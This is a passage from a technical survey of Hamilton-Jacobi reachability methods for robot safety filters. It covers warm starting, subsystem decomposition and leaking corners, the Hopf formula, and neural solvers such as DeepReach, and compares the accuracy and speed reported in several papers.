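The first three rows come from Bui and colleagues, who used first-order slopes, and the last two from Weekly and Bayen, who used fifth-order slopes and 32-bit numbers. The problems and grids also differ, so times are comparable only within each group. In both groups, the developers of the fastest program ran the test. OptimizedDP's timings for five state variables are hard to trust, because it took 7 seconds in one comparison and 0.72 seconds in another with the same grid and slope scheme.

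Bui and colleagues describe ToolboxLS and helperOC as more mature than OptimizedDP, with more accurate schemes and better plotting. The 2022 version of OptimizedDP computed slopes to at most second-order accuracy. *LevelSetPy* (2025) presents a Python package that ran faster on a GPU than on a CPU in every test except the smallest, a system with two state variables, where the time spent moving data to the GPU cancelled the gain. In *Real-Time Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems With An FPGA* (2020), Bui, Lu and colleagues programmed a reconfigurable chip to solve problems with four state variables up to 142 times faster than ToolboxLS.

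Weekly and Bayen solve the two-vehicle game 112 times a second with 51 points per variable, and 35 times a second on a small computer made for robots. With four state variables, only a coarse grid of 31 points per variable was fast enough for real-time use. At these speeds, a robot could recompute its safe set while it moves. A car, for example, could use the road's current friction instead of a worst case fixed months earlier. Weekly and Bayen haven't yet tested a recomputed value function as a safety filter on a robot, which they name as the most direct test of their idea.

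### Starting from an old solution

When the model changes slightly, most of the old table is still nearly right. Warm starting begins the computation from the old value function, or from any other guess $k(x)$, instead of from $\ell$. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) prove how this affects the infinite-horizon value $V$ in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*.

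Their first theorem is that the computation converges to a value at or below the true one for any initial guess. This is because the first minimum with $\ell$ brings the guess down to $\ell$ or lower, and a lower start never leads to a higher result. The final safe set may be too small, but it doesn't include unsafe states.

The second theorem is that if $k$ is at or above the true value everywhere, the result is exact. A computation that starts at the true value stays there, so one that starts higher can't end up lower than the true value, and by the first theorem it can't end up higher either.

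The change determines which theorem applies. If the car's brakes weaken from 4 to 3 m/s², the true value drops from $p - v^2/6$ to $p - v^2/4$. The old table lies above the new answer, so a warm start recovers the new answer exactly. The same is true when the failure set grows or the disturbance gets stronger. However, the table overestimates safety until the computation finishes, so a filter that uses it earlier may let the car crash.

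If a mechanic then repairs the brakes, the table $p - v^2/4$ lies below the new true value. Herbert and colleagues show that a computation started from below never rises above the true value, so a filter can use the table at any moment during the computation. However, the table may stop improving before it reaches the true value. A starting table that is flat and negative everywhere never changes, because its slopes are zero, and it leaves every state marked as unsafe. This happened in one of their deliberately bad examples, but realistic starting tables almost always led to the exact answer. A solver that takes the minimum with the previous value can't start from below, because its values never rise.

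The savings were modest in the eight changes that Herbert and colleagues timed. Six were changes to a simple system with position and speed, and two were changes to a drone model with ten state variables, which they split into smaller systems.

| Change | From $\ell$ | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Larger failure set | 6.4 s | 6.0 s |
| Smaller failure set | 6.0 s | 9.3 s |
| Weaker control | 6.5 s | 6.0 s |
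| Stronger control | 6.8 s | 6.1 s |
| Stronger disturbance | 21.4 s | 7.7 s |
| Weaker disturbance | 6.0 s | 11.7 s |
| Drone, heavier and in more wind | 3.7 h | 2.8 h |
| Drone, lighter and in less wind | 0.68 h | 0.67 h |

The reported 1.6-times speedup from warm starting matches the average over the four changes for which the second theorem guarantees an exact result. Most of that speedup comes from the stronger disturbance. The average over all eight changes is about 1.2, and warm starting was slower in two of them.

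A local update recomputes only the nodes near a change, such as those around a new obstacle. Herbert and colleagues left this to future work, but by the same reasoning, it is conservative if every stored value starts at or below the true one. Updating any of the nodes, in any order, then keeps every value at or below the true one. After its brakes are repaired or an obstacle is removed, the robot can therefore update as many nodes as it has time for.

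A new obstacle makes the old values too high, and the solver must lower the value at every affected node before the table is safe to use. Suppose a wall appears on an open road, and the solver updates only the states within 10 metres of it. A car 20 metres away at 12 m/s keeps its old positive value, although its true value is now -4. The update has to spread outwards until no neighbouring node changes, which at 12 m/s means at least 24 metres from the wall. These arguments hold for exact updates or for the simplest first-order scheme within its stability limit. WENO slopes can break the rule that lower starting values give lower results, so using them still requires an allowance for numerical error.

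## Splitting large systems into smaller ones

A drone model with ten state variables is far too large to solve on a grid, but some of its variables hardly affect the others. An engineer can often solve several small problems instead and combine their values into one for the whole system. Depending on the system and the task, the combined value may be exact, too low or too high, and a value that is too high can make unsafe states look safe.

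### Self-contained subsystems

Suppose a car can steer but always drives at 5 m/s. Its state is its position, $x$ metres east and $y$ metres north, and its heading $\theta$, measured anticlockwise from east:

$$x' = 5\cos\theta, \qquad y' = 5\sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = u,$$

where the turn rate $u$ lies between -1 and 1 radian per second. The rate $x'$ doesn't depend on $y$, and $y'$ doesn't depend on $x$. The pair $(x,\theta)$ is therefore a complete system by itself, and so is $(y,\theta)$. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, call such a group of states a self-contained subsystem. Subsystems may have states and controls in common, as these two share $\theta$ and $u$.

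With 100 points per variable, the full grid has a million nodes, while the two smaller grids have 10,000 each. In a test by Chen and colleagues with 251 points per variable, the computation took about 80 minutes on the full grid and 30 seconds on the two smaller ones. The resulting sets looked identical when plotted.

To combine the two results, the engineer has to split the failure set as well. Take a block one metre square, centred on the origin. The car is inside it only if it is in the strip $|x| \le 0.5$ and also in the strip $|y| \le 0.5$, so the margin is the larger of $\ell_1 = |x| - 0.5$ and $\ell_2 = |y| - 0.5$. If only the final moment counts, the value is

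$$V = \max\{V_1(x,\theta),\ V_2(y,\theta)\}.$$

This is exact because any steering that ends outside the block ends outside at least one strip, and the computation for that strip already includes that steering.

If the car must instead satisfy both conditions at once, for example by staying clear of two walls, the natural combination is the smaller of the two values. But one subsystem may reach its value by steering left and the other by steering right. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for systems without disturbance.

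| Task at the final time | Combined value | Subsystems share a control | Separate controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a block (being outside either strip is enough) | Larger | Exact | Exact |
| Avoid two walls (the car must clear both) | Smaller | Can be too high | Exact |
| Reach either of two strips | Larger | Exact | Exact |
| Reach a parking bay (the car must be in both strips) | Smaller | Can be too high | Exact |

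Controls are separate only if no control affects both subsystems, either directly or through a shared state. Chen and Tomlin (2015) had earlier proved exactness for subsystems with nothing in common, in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*.

A disturbance that acts on both subsystems makes the otherwise exact results conservative. The split computation chooses the worst disturbance for each subsystem separately, although the disturbance can take only one value at a time. When Chen and colleagues added a disturbance to the car's heading, the combined unsafe set was visibly larger than the directly computed one. With disturbances only on $x$ and $y$, the two sets matched.

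### Safety over a whole run

A safety filter has to prevent failure at every moment, but combining the subsystems over a whole run loses timing information. Suppose the car is at the origin, heading north-east, and the obstacle is a post occupying $x$ from 0.5 to 0.7 and $y$ from 1.2 to 1.4. Even at full lock, the car travels another 1.46 metres east before it points north, so it can't avoid crossing the post's $x$ strip. By symmetry, it can't avoid crossing the $y$ strip either. Both subsystem values are therefore negative, yet the car can miss the post by driving straight, because it leaves the $x$ strip before it enters the $y$ strip.

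Chen and colleagues handle this by combining the subsystems separately for each horizon and marking a state as unsafe if it is unsafe at the end of any of them. They state that the result is exact as long as the unsafe set is not empty at any of these horizons, but this condition isn't sufficient. Suppose a vehicle on a track must move forwards at between 1 and 2 m/s, and a barrier 10 centimetres thick stands one metre ahead. The vehicle will hit the barrier within a second. At the fastest speed, it would have passed through the barrier (as the model allows) after 0.55 seconds, while at the slowest it would reach the barrier only after one second. There is no single moment at which *every* control puts the vehicle inside the barrier, so the method marks the state as safe. Adding an obstacle 100 metres thick a kilometre down the track satisfies the theorem's condition for a two-second horizon,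 but the method still marks the original state as safe.

For a filter, it is safer to solve the ordinary avoidance equation in each subsystem and use the larger value. If $V_1$ is positive, the car can steer to stay out of the $x$ strip, and therefore away from the obstacle, for the whole run. Apart from numerical error, the combined value is never too high, though it can be too low, as with the post.

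### Drones with six and ten state variables

Chen and colleagues applied the method to two drone models whose exact sets, as far as they knew, nobody had been able to compute before. The first drone moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables: two positions, two velocities, a tilt angle and its rate of change. They split this model into two subsystems with four variables each, which share the tilt and its rate, and computed the states from which the drone can't avoid a box two metres wide.

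The second has ten state variables and flies near hover in three dimensions, with wind of up to 0.5 m/s horizontally and 1 m/s vertically. It splits into subsystems of four, four and two variables. The task was to enter a box within one second, which requires success in all three subsystems. Because the subsystems share no states, controls or disturbances, each can use its own best control, so the reconstruction is exact.

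*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) splits a ten-variable drone model into four-variable subsystems and a two-variable one. The full model would need a grid of about $10^{17}$ points, while each four-variable subsystem needs 5.76 million and the two-variable subsystem needs 10,000. One of the four-variable computations still took 1.6 hours. An improved framework reduced that to 144 seconds, and to 42 seconds when it updated an existing safe set for new disturbances.

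### Leaking corners

The errors that arise when subsystems need different values of a shared control are called leaking corners. Suppose the car is driving north-east into the corner of a large room, two metres from both the east and north walls. If it turns left as sharply as it can, it gets 1.46 metres closer to the east wall, so the first subsystem has a value of 0.54. If it turns right as sharply as it can, it gets 1.46 metres closer to the north wall, so the second value is also 0.54. The combined value is 0.54, so the filter treats the car as safe.

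However, the car can't turn both ways. If it turns left, it has to keep turning until it points west, and by then it has travelled 8.54 metres north. The true value is therefore -6.54, which means a crash is unavoidable, but taking the smaller of the two values fails to show this.

Leaking corners can also appear when the subsystems have different controls that share a limit. For example, a point that can move at up to 1 m/s in any direction might be split into an east subsystem and a north subsystem. If each subsystem uses the full 1 m/s, the point would have to move diagonally at 1.41 m/s, which exceeds its limit.

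He, Mariappan and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, correct such errors by first finding the states where the two subsystem values are close. If subsystem 1 has the lower value, it should get the control it needs. Subsystem 2 then does worse than it would alone, but this matters only if its value drops below that of subsystem 1. States where the values differ by more than the largest possible drop, $\Delta$, therefore need no correction. For the point moving at 1 m/s, $\Delta$ is 0.02 metres over a step of 0.02 seconds.

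The algorithm then applies one step of the full equation at each flagged state. If the value changes, it also checks the neighbouring states, continuing outwards until nothing changes. It can therefore correct leaking corners that the first step missed. On a 101-by-101 grid, the point had 1,344 leaking corners after ten steps, and the threshold flagged 1,001 of them. After the repair, every value on the grid was within the 0.001 tolerance of the direct solution.

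The speedup shrinks as the horizon grows because the faulty region spreads. The repaired computation was about 16 times faster than the direct one for a single step but only twice as fast for ten. For a planar drone with six state variables and 21 points per variable, about 4.5% of the 86 million grid nodes had wrong values after one step. Computing a 0.1-second horizon took 263 seconds, including 251 for the repair. That code did not run in parallel, so a better implementation could be much faster. But the repair also needs a full-size table, which rules it out for the ten-variable drone.

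The repaired values are guaranteed to equal those of a direct computation on the same grid, provided the search starts somewhere in every connected region of leaking corners. This requires each region to contain a state where the two subsystem values are equal, which He and colleagues assume but don't prove. Their model also has no disturbance. An earlier method from 2023 worked only with self-contained subsystems that have a single control input.

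### Leaving states out

Many systems have no self-contained subsystems. An engineer can still drop a state variable from the model if its range is known, by letting the opponent choose its value at every instant. Mitchell and Tomlin (2002), in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections*, repeat this with different variables left out. Each small computation overestimates the unsafe set because the opponent's choices include the missing variables' true values. A state is then unsafe only if every computation marks it as unsafe, so the combined value is the largest of the separate ones. They conjectured that the combined result never underestimates the unsafe set and demonstrated the method on the two-vehicle pursuit game, using two-variable computations for a three-variable system.

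How conservative the result becomes depends on which state is dropped. Suppose the car closing on a wall has brakes that weaken from 4 to 3.5 m/s² as they heat up. If the engineer drops the brake temperature and lets the opponent choose it, the guaranteed deceleration falls from 3 to 2.5 m/s², and the stopping distance from 12 m/s rises from 24 to 28.8 metres. That increase may be acceptable in exchange for removing one variable. If the engineer instead drops the speed, which ranges from 0 to 20 m/s, the opponent can always choose 20 m/s, and the car is unsafe at every distance from the wall.

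Li and Chen (2019), in *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition*, draw a graph of which states influence which others and use it to decide what each subsystem must include. For linear systems, Bansal and colleagues describe methods that keep the overestimate small by changing coordinates before splitting the system.

### The Hopf formula

A filter needs the value and its gradient only at the machine's current state. For some systems, the Hopf formula gives both without a grid. Eberhard Hopf published it in 1965, and in 2016 Jérôme Darbon and Stanley Osher developed fast algorithms for evaluating it. If the dynamics don't depend on the state and only the margin at the final time counts, the value with $T$ seconds left is

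$$V = \max_q \left\{ q\cdot x - \ell^*(q) + \int_0^T H(q,\tau)\,d\tau \right\}, \qquad \ell^*(q) = \max_x \{ q\cdot x - \ell(x) \}.$$

Here $q$ is a candidate gradient, $\tau$ is the time left, and $H(q,\tau)$ is the Hamiltonian with $q$ in place of $\nabla V$. The first two terms describe the highest plane with slope $q$ that lies below the margin function. The integral is how far the two players raise or lower that plane in $T$ seconds. The value is the height at $x$ of the plane that is highest there, and the gradient is that plane's slope.

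On the canal, where a boat without an engine drifts at up to 1 m/s near a rock and the margin is $|x|-1$, planes with slopes between -1 and 1 fit below the margin. All of them pass through -1 at the rock, and the current lowers each by $|q|T$. The formula gives

$$V = \max_{|q|\le 1} \{ qx - 1 - |q|T \} = \max(|x| - T,\ 0) - 1,$$

which is the correct viscosity solution, including the flat part around the rock.

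The car closing on a wall needs a change of coordinates first, because its distance $p$ changes at a rate that depends on its speed. The engineer can replace $p$ with $p - v\tau$, the distance at which the car would end up if it coasted. This changes at the rate $-\tau(u+d)$, which doesn't depend on the state. The only plane that fits below the margin $p$ is the margin itself, and the Hamiltonian is $3\tau$, so

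$$V = p - vT + \tfrac{3}{2}T^2.$$

This is the margin at the final time, so it does not reflect any earlier crash. Taking the smallest value over all shorter horizons gives the correct safety value. For other systems, this shortcut can miss failures the same way it missed the thin barrier.

The same change of coordinates works for every linear system. The formula also requires a convex margin function, and therefore a convex failure set, such as a disc or everything behind a wall. *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Sharpless, Chow and Herbert, 2024) adds a condition on the Hamiltonian: the general formula is exact if $H$ is convex or concave in $q$. Otherwise, its value may be too low. In avoidance problems, a value that is too low is conservative. Stopping the search for the best $q$ too early is also conservative, because every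 $q$ gives a lower bound. For a controller that has to reach a target, an error in the formula can make the task look possible when it isn't.

Sharpless and colleagues report that researchers have used the formula for linear systems with up to 4,096 state variables. By comparison, *Time-Optimal Collaborative Guidance Using the Generalized Hopf Formula* (2017) cites a four-variable game of capture the flag that took four minutes to solve on a grid with 30 points per variable, and an hour with 45 points and higher accuracy.

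### Hopf methods for nonlinear systems

Replacing a nonlinear system with a linear approximation does not by itself guarantee safety. Sharpless and colleagues recover a guarantee by treating the approximation error as an additional disturbance. They first compute a region that contains every path into the failure set, whatever the controller and the disturbance do. They then find the linear model's largest error in that region and let the disturbance include any error up to that size. If the controller can keep the linear model out of the failure set under these conditions, it can also keep the nonlinear system out.

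A larger region makes the result more pessimistic. Suppose air resistance slows the car by $0.0004v^2$. For speeds up to 20 m/s, the best straight-line approximation is off by at most 0.02 m/s², which is negligible next to a disturbance of 1 m/s². For speeds up to 40 m/s, the largest error is four times as big. The largest example in the paper is a five-car pursuit game with 15 state variables. *State-Augmented Linear Games with Antagonistic Error for High-Dimensional, Nonlinear Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Sharpless, Chow and Herbert, 2024) adds state variables to make the linear model more accurate. The fast linear solutions can also help train neural solvers.

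Sutavani and Vaidya (2026), in *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary*, instead use Koopman eigenfunctions as coordinates. Near an equilibrium of a nonlinear system, these functions of the state grow or decay at constant rates without control or disturbance, so the system's motion is then exactly linear in the new coordinates. The effect of the control and the disturbance still varies with the state. The method can either average this effect, which gives an approximate value that may be too high or too low, or bound it from above and below, which gives upper and lower bounds on the true value.

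They tested the bounds only on a system with two state variables and known eigenfunctions, where the resulting sets enclosed the grid solution. For robot arms with four and six state variables, they used averaging instead. On the four-variable arm, the method generally overestimated the set of states from which the arm could reach its target. They had no reference solution for the six-variable arm because their grid software ran out of memory at 21 points per variable. He and colleagues handled a grid of that size with different software, so an independent check seems feasible.

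| Method | Required structure | Direction of error | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained subsystems, success in either is enough | Groups of states that evolve without the others | None at a final time; safe side if they share a disturbance | 6 variables |
| Self-contained subsystems, success in all required | As above, with separate controls | None if they share no disturbance | 10 variables |
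| The same task with a shared control | Groups of states that evolve without the others | Unsafe side at leaking corners | 6 variables, repaired over 0.1 s |
| Missing states as disturbances | A known range for each missing state | Safe side | 3 variables |
| Hopf formula | Linear dynamics, convex failure set | None if $H$ is convex or concave; otherwise safe side for avoidance | 4,096 variables |
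| Hopf formula with linearisation error as an opponent | A bound on the error along every path to failure | Safe side | 15 variables |
| Koopman coordinates, averaged inputs | A suitable equilibrium | Either side | 6 variables |
| Koopman coordinates, bounded inputs | As above, with bounds on the effect of the inputs | True value lies between two bounds | 2 variables |

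## Training neural networks on the equation

Grid methods are practical only for systems with few state variables, and decomposition and the Hopf formula require dynamics with a convenient structure. Many systems meet neither condition. A neural network that maps a state and a time to a value can represent the value function of such a system without a grid. The correct values are unknown, so training instead reduces the network's error in satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which a computer can calculate at any state and time. Bansal and Tomlin (2020) used this idea to build a reachability solver in *DeepReach*.

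### DeepReach

Neural solvers usually let time run from 0 to $T$ instead of ending at zero, so the time left is $T-t$ and the final condition is $V(x,T)=\ell(x)$. Let $V_\theta(x,t)$ be the network's output, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. The residual is the right-hand side of the avoidance equation with $V_\theta$ in place of $V$:

$$R_\theta(x,t) = \min\left\{ \ell(x) - V_\theta,\ \frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t} + H(x,\nabla V_\theta) \right\}.$$

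The true value function has a residual of zero wherever it is smooth. DeepReach adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two parts, each averaged over randomly chosen points:

$$L(\theta) = \operatorname{mean}\,|V_\theta(x,T) - \ell(x)| \;+\; \lambda\, \operatorname{mean}\,|R_\theta(x,t)|.$$

The number $\lambda$ balances the two. Without the first part, the network could settle on a false constant solution such as -20. In 2024 Aditya Singh, Zeyuan Feng and Somil Bansal replaced this part with a network of the form

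$$V_\theta(x,t) = \ell(x) + (T-t)\,N_\theta(x,t).$$

The second term vanishes at $t=T$, so the final condition holds whatever the weights are.

The loss and the safe control both depend on the network's gradients. The common ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps between pieces. DeepReach instead uses sine activations, which have smooth derivatives.

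Training moves backward in time. The network first learns the margin at the final time, and then the range of sampled times gradually extends back towards zero. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw random states (65,000 in DeepReach) and a time for each from the range reached so far.
2. Compute the value at each point and, by automatic differentiation, its derivatives.
3. Compute the Hamiltonian and the residual.
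4. Change the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and extend the time range a little.

Suppose $N_\theta = -v$ and the car is 20 metres from the wall at 12 m/s. This output is nearly right just before the final time, when braking has had no time to help. With two seconds left, the value is $20 - 2 \times 12 = -4$. Its time derivative is 12 and its slope along speed is -2, so the Hamiltonian is $-12 + 3 \times 2 = -6$ and the residual is 6. A positive residual means the value is too low. The correct output is $N_\theta = -v + 1.5(T-t)$, which is -9 here and gives the exact two-second value of 2.

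Bansal and Tomlin first tested the solver on the two-vehicle pursuit game with three state variables. After 16 hours of training on one GPU, the network misclassified 0.43% of the volume. With ReLU or either of two other common activation functions in place of the sine, the mean squared error was about ten times as large. They then described the same game with six variables, using a separate position and heading for each vehicle, which is too many for a fine grid. Training took 17 hours, and the network was about as accurate as before, because the value function had become no more complicated.

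In a nine-variable game with one pursuer and two evaders, there were states from which each evader could escape the pursuer alone, but the pursuer could force the two evaders to collide with each other. Pairwise games do not capture this danger. The last test had ten variables and involved two cars that must pass a stranded vehicle on a narrow road. Bansal and Tomlin suspected that the value functions of many robots have a simpler structure than their number of variables suggests, but they did not claim to have overcome the curse of dimensionality.

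### How a small residual can hide a wrong safe set

The loss is an average, so a network can have a tiny loss and a badly wrong value function. For the canal without a rock, the false solution $3 + \min(|x| - (T-t),\ 0)$ meets the final condition and breaks the equation only at its kink at $x=0$. If a network rounds off that kink over one centimetre, the average residual over 20 metres of canal is at most 0.0005. With five seconds left, the network's value at the midpoint is about -2, but the correct value is 3.

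A residual that is small at *every* state and time would rule this out. If its size never exceeds $\varepsilon$ and the final condition holds, the comparison principle limits the error in the value to $\varepsilon(1+T)$. Random sampling cannot establish that the residual is small everywhere, because the samples can miss a centimetre-wide region where it is large.

Small errors can also build up over the horizon. Suppose the car's network has a residual of -0.1 throughout the last four seconds. The value with four seconds left is then 0.4 metres too high. At 12 m/s and 23.7 metres from the wall, the network therefore gives 0.1 instead of -0.3.

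Whether a filter works depends on the states near the boundary, which may be a small part of the state space. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) studied a quadrotor with 13 state variables near a cylindrical obstacle. The failure set filled 3.1% of the state space, and their best solver certified 93.7% as safe. A plain collision checker would therefore classify about 97% of the states correctly, and almost all the difficulty is in classifying the remaining 3%.

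They also found that DeepReach failed on a problem that a grid solves easily, a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling. The version of DeepReach with the exact final condition converged to a safe set that was far too optimistic. On a racing car with seven state variables, training never moved the network away from the margin function, so it was no better than a collision checker.

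### Judging accuracy without a grid solution

Above about six state variables, there is usually no grid solution to compare with, so researchers rely on rollouts. They pick random states, run the controller derived from the network, and compare each outcome with the sign of the value. This tests only whether the value function and its controller agree, not whether either is right. For example, a crash may result from a poor controller even if the starting state was safe. If the system has a disturbance, the rollout must simulate that too. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026) uses the disturbance that is worst according to the learned value function, so an inaccurate value function can make the test too easy by selecting a weak disturbance.

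A network's predictions can also match its controller's outcomes perfectly and still be useless, as when the network marks every state as unsafe and the controller always crashes. Feng, Qiu and Bansal therefore measure the verified volume. They raise the threshold on the value until a statistical test indicates that at most 0.1% of the states above it fail, and report the share of the state space still above the threshold.

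The standard rates are easy to misread. Park and Tu report a "precision" whose printed formula is the one for recall, so it doesn't fall when the network marks unsafe states as safe. Their intersection over union does fall, because it divides the number of states that are safe in both prediction and rollout by the number that are safe in at least one. Feng and colleagues, whose gradient-free solver reached 80 variables, ran a test in which every starting state was safe by construction. Only 286 of 100,000 runs failed, but the false positive rate was 100% because it is the share of failed runs that the network had marked as safe.

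Some high-dimensional benchmarks do have exact solutions, because they consist of small problems joined together. The most common is the publisher-subscriber system, here with 40 variables:

$$x_0' = a x_0 + 20 \sin(x_0)\, x_0^2, \qquad x_i' = a x_i - x_0 + b u_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,39.$$

The publisher $x_0$ affects every subscriber $x_i$, but no subscriber affects anything else. Each pair $(x_0,x_i)$ is therefore a self-contained subsystem with its own control. All 39 pairs obey the same equations, so a two-variable grid gives the reference solution. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) similarly builds a benchmark from $N$ independent copies of a two-variable pursuit game.

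Success on these benchmarks shows that a network can handle many inputs, but it is much weaker evidence that one can handle a machine whose 40 variables all interact. The quadrotor, the racing car and the narrow road have fewer variables, but they are harder tests.

### Labels from planned trajectories

The equation gives a weak training signal because it constrains only derivatives, so a wrong function can satisfy it over large regions. Feng, Qiu and Bansal also train the network on approximate values from model predictive control. For a random state and time, their planner simulates 100 control sequences, keeps the one whose worst margin is largest, and samples 100 variations of it. After ten rounds, the largest worst margin found becomes the label. Because a simulated control sequence achieves that margin, the label never exceeds the true value, apart from time-step error.

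Each planned trajectory yields many labels, because the part that follows any state along it is also a plan from that state. For the drone, planning from 300 starting states produced about 10,000 labels in roughly a second.

Training has three stages. The network first fits the labels alone. It then minimises the residual and the label error together as the time horizon extends backward, with the two terms weighted to have equal influence. The final stage increases the penalty for marking an unsafe state as safe. Long plans are noisy, so the planner makes new labels each time the horizon grows by 0.2 seconds. It plans only the newest 0.2 seconds and uses the network's value at the end of the plan.

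The table gives the verified volume as a share of the state space. The drone's true safe set fills 26.2%.

| Problem | State variables | Equation only | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 2, plus a thrust setting | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Quadrotor near a cylinder | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| Racing car on a track | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |

Training on labels alone fails even with many labels. For the drone, about 10 million labels produced a noisy value function with a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.009 for the combined method. Skipping the first or the last stage barely worsened the results for the drone and the quadrotor, but lowered the racing car's result by about ten percentage points. When training did not move backward in time, the verified volume fell to zero for both the quadrotor and the racing car.

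The racing car also needed about ten times as many starting states as the quadrotor, despite having fewer variables. Its tyres make the dynamics change abruptly, and its track has a complicated shape. In 30 simulated runs of up to 25 seconds, a controller trained by imitation crashed every time, after 36 metres on average. The same controller never crashed when its commands passed through a filter that used the learned value function.

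The planner searches only over controls, so this version does not include a disturbance. In a game, a label would have to account for the opponent's best reply to each plan. Park and Tu note that later work extended the method to two players.

### Choosing where to check the equation

Another way to strengthen the signal is to evaluate the residual at more useful points. Sampling where the residual was already large worked worse than uniform sampling in Park and Tu's racing car experiment, lowering the intersection over union from 0.70 to 0.42.

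Park and Tu's method, Steer2Reach, samples states along trajectories. It simulates the system from random starting states with the control and disturbance that are best according to the current network, adds a little random noise, and evaluates the residual at the states visited. As the network improves, the samples move towards the states the system reaches when both the control and the disturbance are chosen well. Park and Tu also write the value as the margin minus $(T-t)$ times a non-negative quantity, so the network's value can never exceed the margin.

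They compared it with the planner-based method of Feng, Qiu and Bansal. The error in the second and third columns is the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square true value.

| Problem | Error, planned labels | Error, steered samples | Overlap, planned labels | Overlap, steered samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone (2 variables) | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Pursuit game (3) | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.991 | 0.985 |
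| Racing car (7) | no reference | no reference | 0.960 | 0.736 |
| Quadrotor (13) | no reference | no reference | 0.988 | 0.954 |
| Publisher-subscriber (40) | 0.568 | 0.098 | 0.983 | 0.988 |

The overlap is the intersection over union. Steering does well on the publisher-subscriber system, which Park and Tu extend to 500 variables, and less well on the two hardest machines. Park and Tu attribute the racing result to terms in the car's equations that divide by the speed and its square, which make small simulation errors grow and put the samples in the wrong places. Discarding stray samples or moving them back into range didn't help, because it distorted where the remaining samples lay. Planned labels tolerate such errors better. For simple dynamics, steering seems the better choice, since it needs neither a planner nor separate training stages.

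Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, put samples on the boundary of the safe set directly. A trajectory on this boundary only just avoids failure, so it touches the failure set without crossing into it. Pontryagin's principle, a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory must meet, makes it possible to trace such a trajectory backward:

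1. Find a state on the edge of the failure set where the best control holds the margin momentarily constant, so that $\ell = 0$ and $\nabla\ell \cdot f = 0$.
2. Start a vector $q$ at $\nabla\ell$. It plays the part of the value function's gradient along the trajectory.
3. Integrate the state and $q$ backward in time, always with the control that maximises $q \cdot f$.

For the car, the margin is $p$ and changes at the rate $-v$, so the only such state is the car stopped with its bumper touching the wall. Tracing full braking backward from there gives the boundary $p = v^2/8$, or 18 metres at 12 m/s. The method leaves out disturbances, and this boundary is exact when there are none.

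The proof assumes that the control continues smoothly after the trajectory touches the failure set. The conditions therefore miss trajectories in which a machine that can reverse its velocity instantly runs straight at an obstacle and still escapes. Dallas and colleagues tested the method on a filter for a human-driven racing car with eight state variables. They report that adding the boundary samples made training faster and reduced failures. The filter takes about 3 milliseconds to run.

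### Hamiltonians without a formula

All these solvers evaluate the Hamiltonian at every sample. For the car this takes one line, because the best inputs lie at the ends of their ranges. But if, for example, faster movement drains a battery at a rate that grows with the square of the speed, the best input may lie inside its range, and a numerical optimiser then has to find it at every sample in every training step.

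Running the optimiser takes a manageable amount of computation. Computing the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, which training needs, is harder because the weights affect the optimiser's answer. Differentiating through all the optimiser's iterations takes a lot of memory, and the usual alternative requires solving an additional system of linear equations at each sample.

Li and colleagues prove that neither is necessary. Suppose the control maximises $au - u^2$, where $a$ comes from the network's gradient. The best control is $u = a/2$, the maximum is $a^2/4$, and its derivative is $a/2$. Treating $u$ as a constant and differentiating $au - u^2$ with respect to $a$ gives $u$, which is also $a/2$. The change in $u$ contributes nothing, because at the maximum a small change in $u$ has no first-order effect. The same holds for the game between control and disturbance:

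$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta} = f(x,u^*,d^*) \cdot \frac{\partial (\nabla V_\theta)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $u^*$ and $d^*$ are the optimal inputs. The theorem also covers inputs at the ends of their ranges. It requires convex input sets, a single optimal pair of inputs, and a game in which it makes no difference who chooses first.

On a pursuit game where both players spend energy to move, the network's unsafe set differed from a grid solution by 0.11% of the volume. The other tests, which include the copied version of this game, have up to 50 variables. The method makes more systems solvable, but it trains on the same average residual as DeepReach, so it can still produce the same false solutions.

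### Working backward in windows

Feng and colleagues address errors that accumulate over long horizons, and avoid the value function's gradient altogether. Their solver uses time steps and the Bellman equation for the worst moment, here with a disturbance and a finite horizon:

$$V(x,k) = \min\left\{\ell(x),\ \max_u \min_d V(x_{\text{next}},k+1)\right\}.$$

To choose an input, the solver tries both ends of its range and compares the values at the next state. With the value function $p - v^2/6$ and a step of 0.1 seconds, full acceleration from 20 metres and 12 m/s leads to a value of about -6.8, and full braking to about -3.6, so the solver picks braking because its value is higher. For each disturbance, it picks the end that gives the lower value. A second network learns to imitate these choices. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the control and disturbance networks usually train against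 each other while the value estimate also changes, which can make training unstable.

The solver divides the time horizon into windows and trains separate networks for each, starting with the last window. When a window's networks have nearly converged, the solver runs the learned controller and disturbance through the window, corrects the value network against the results, and freezes it. The frozen network serves as the final condition for the window before it. Without the correction, an error in one window would pass into all the earlier ones.

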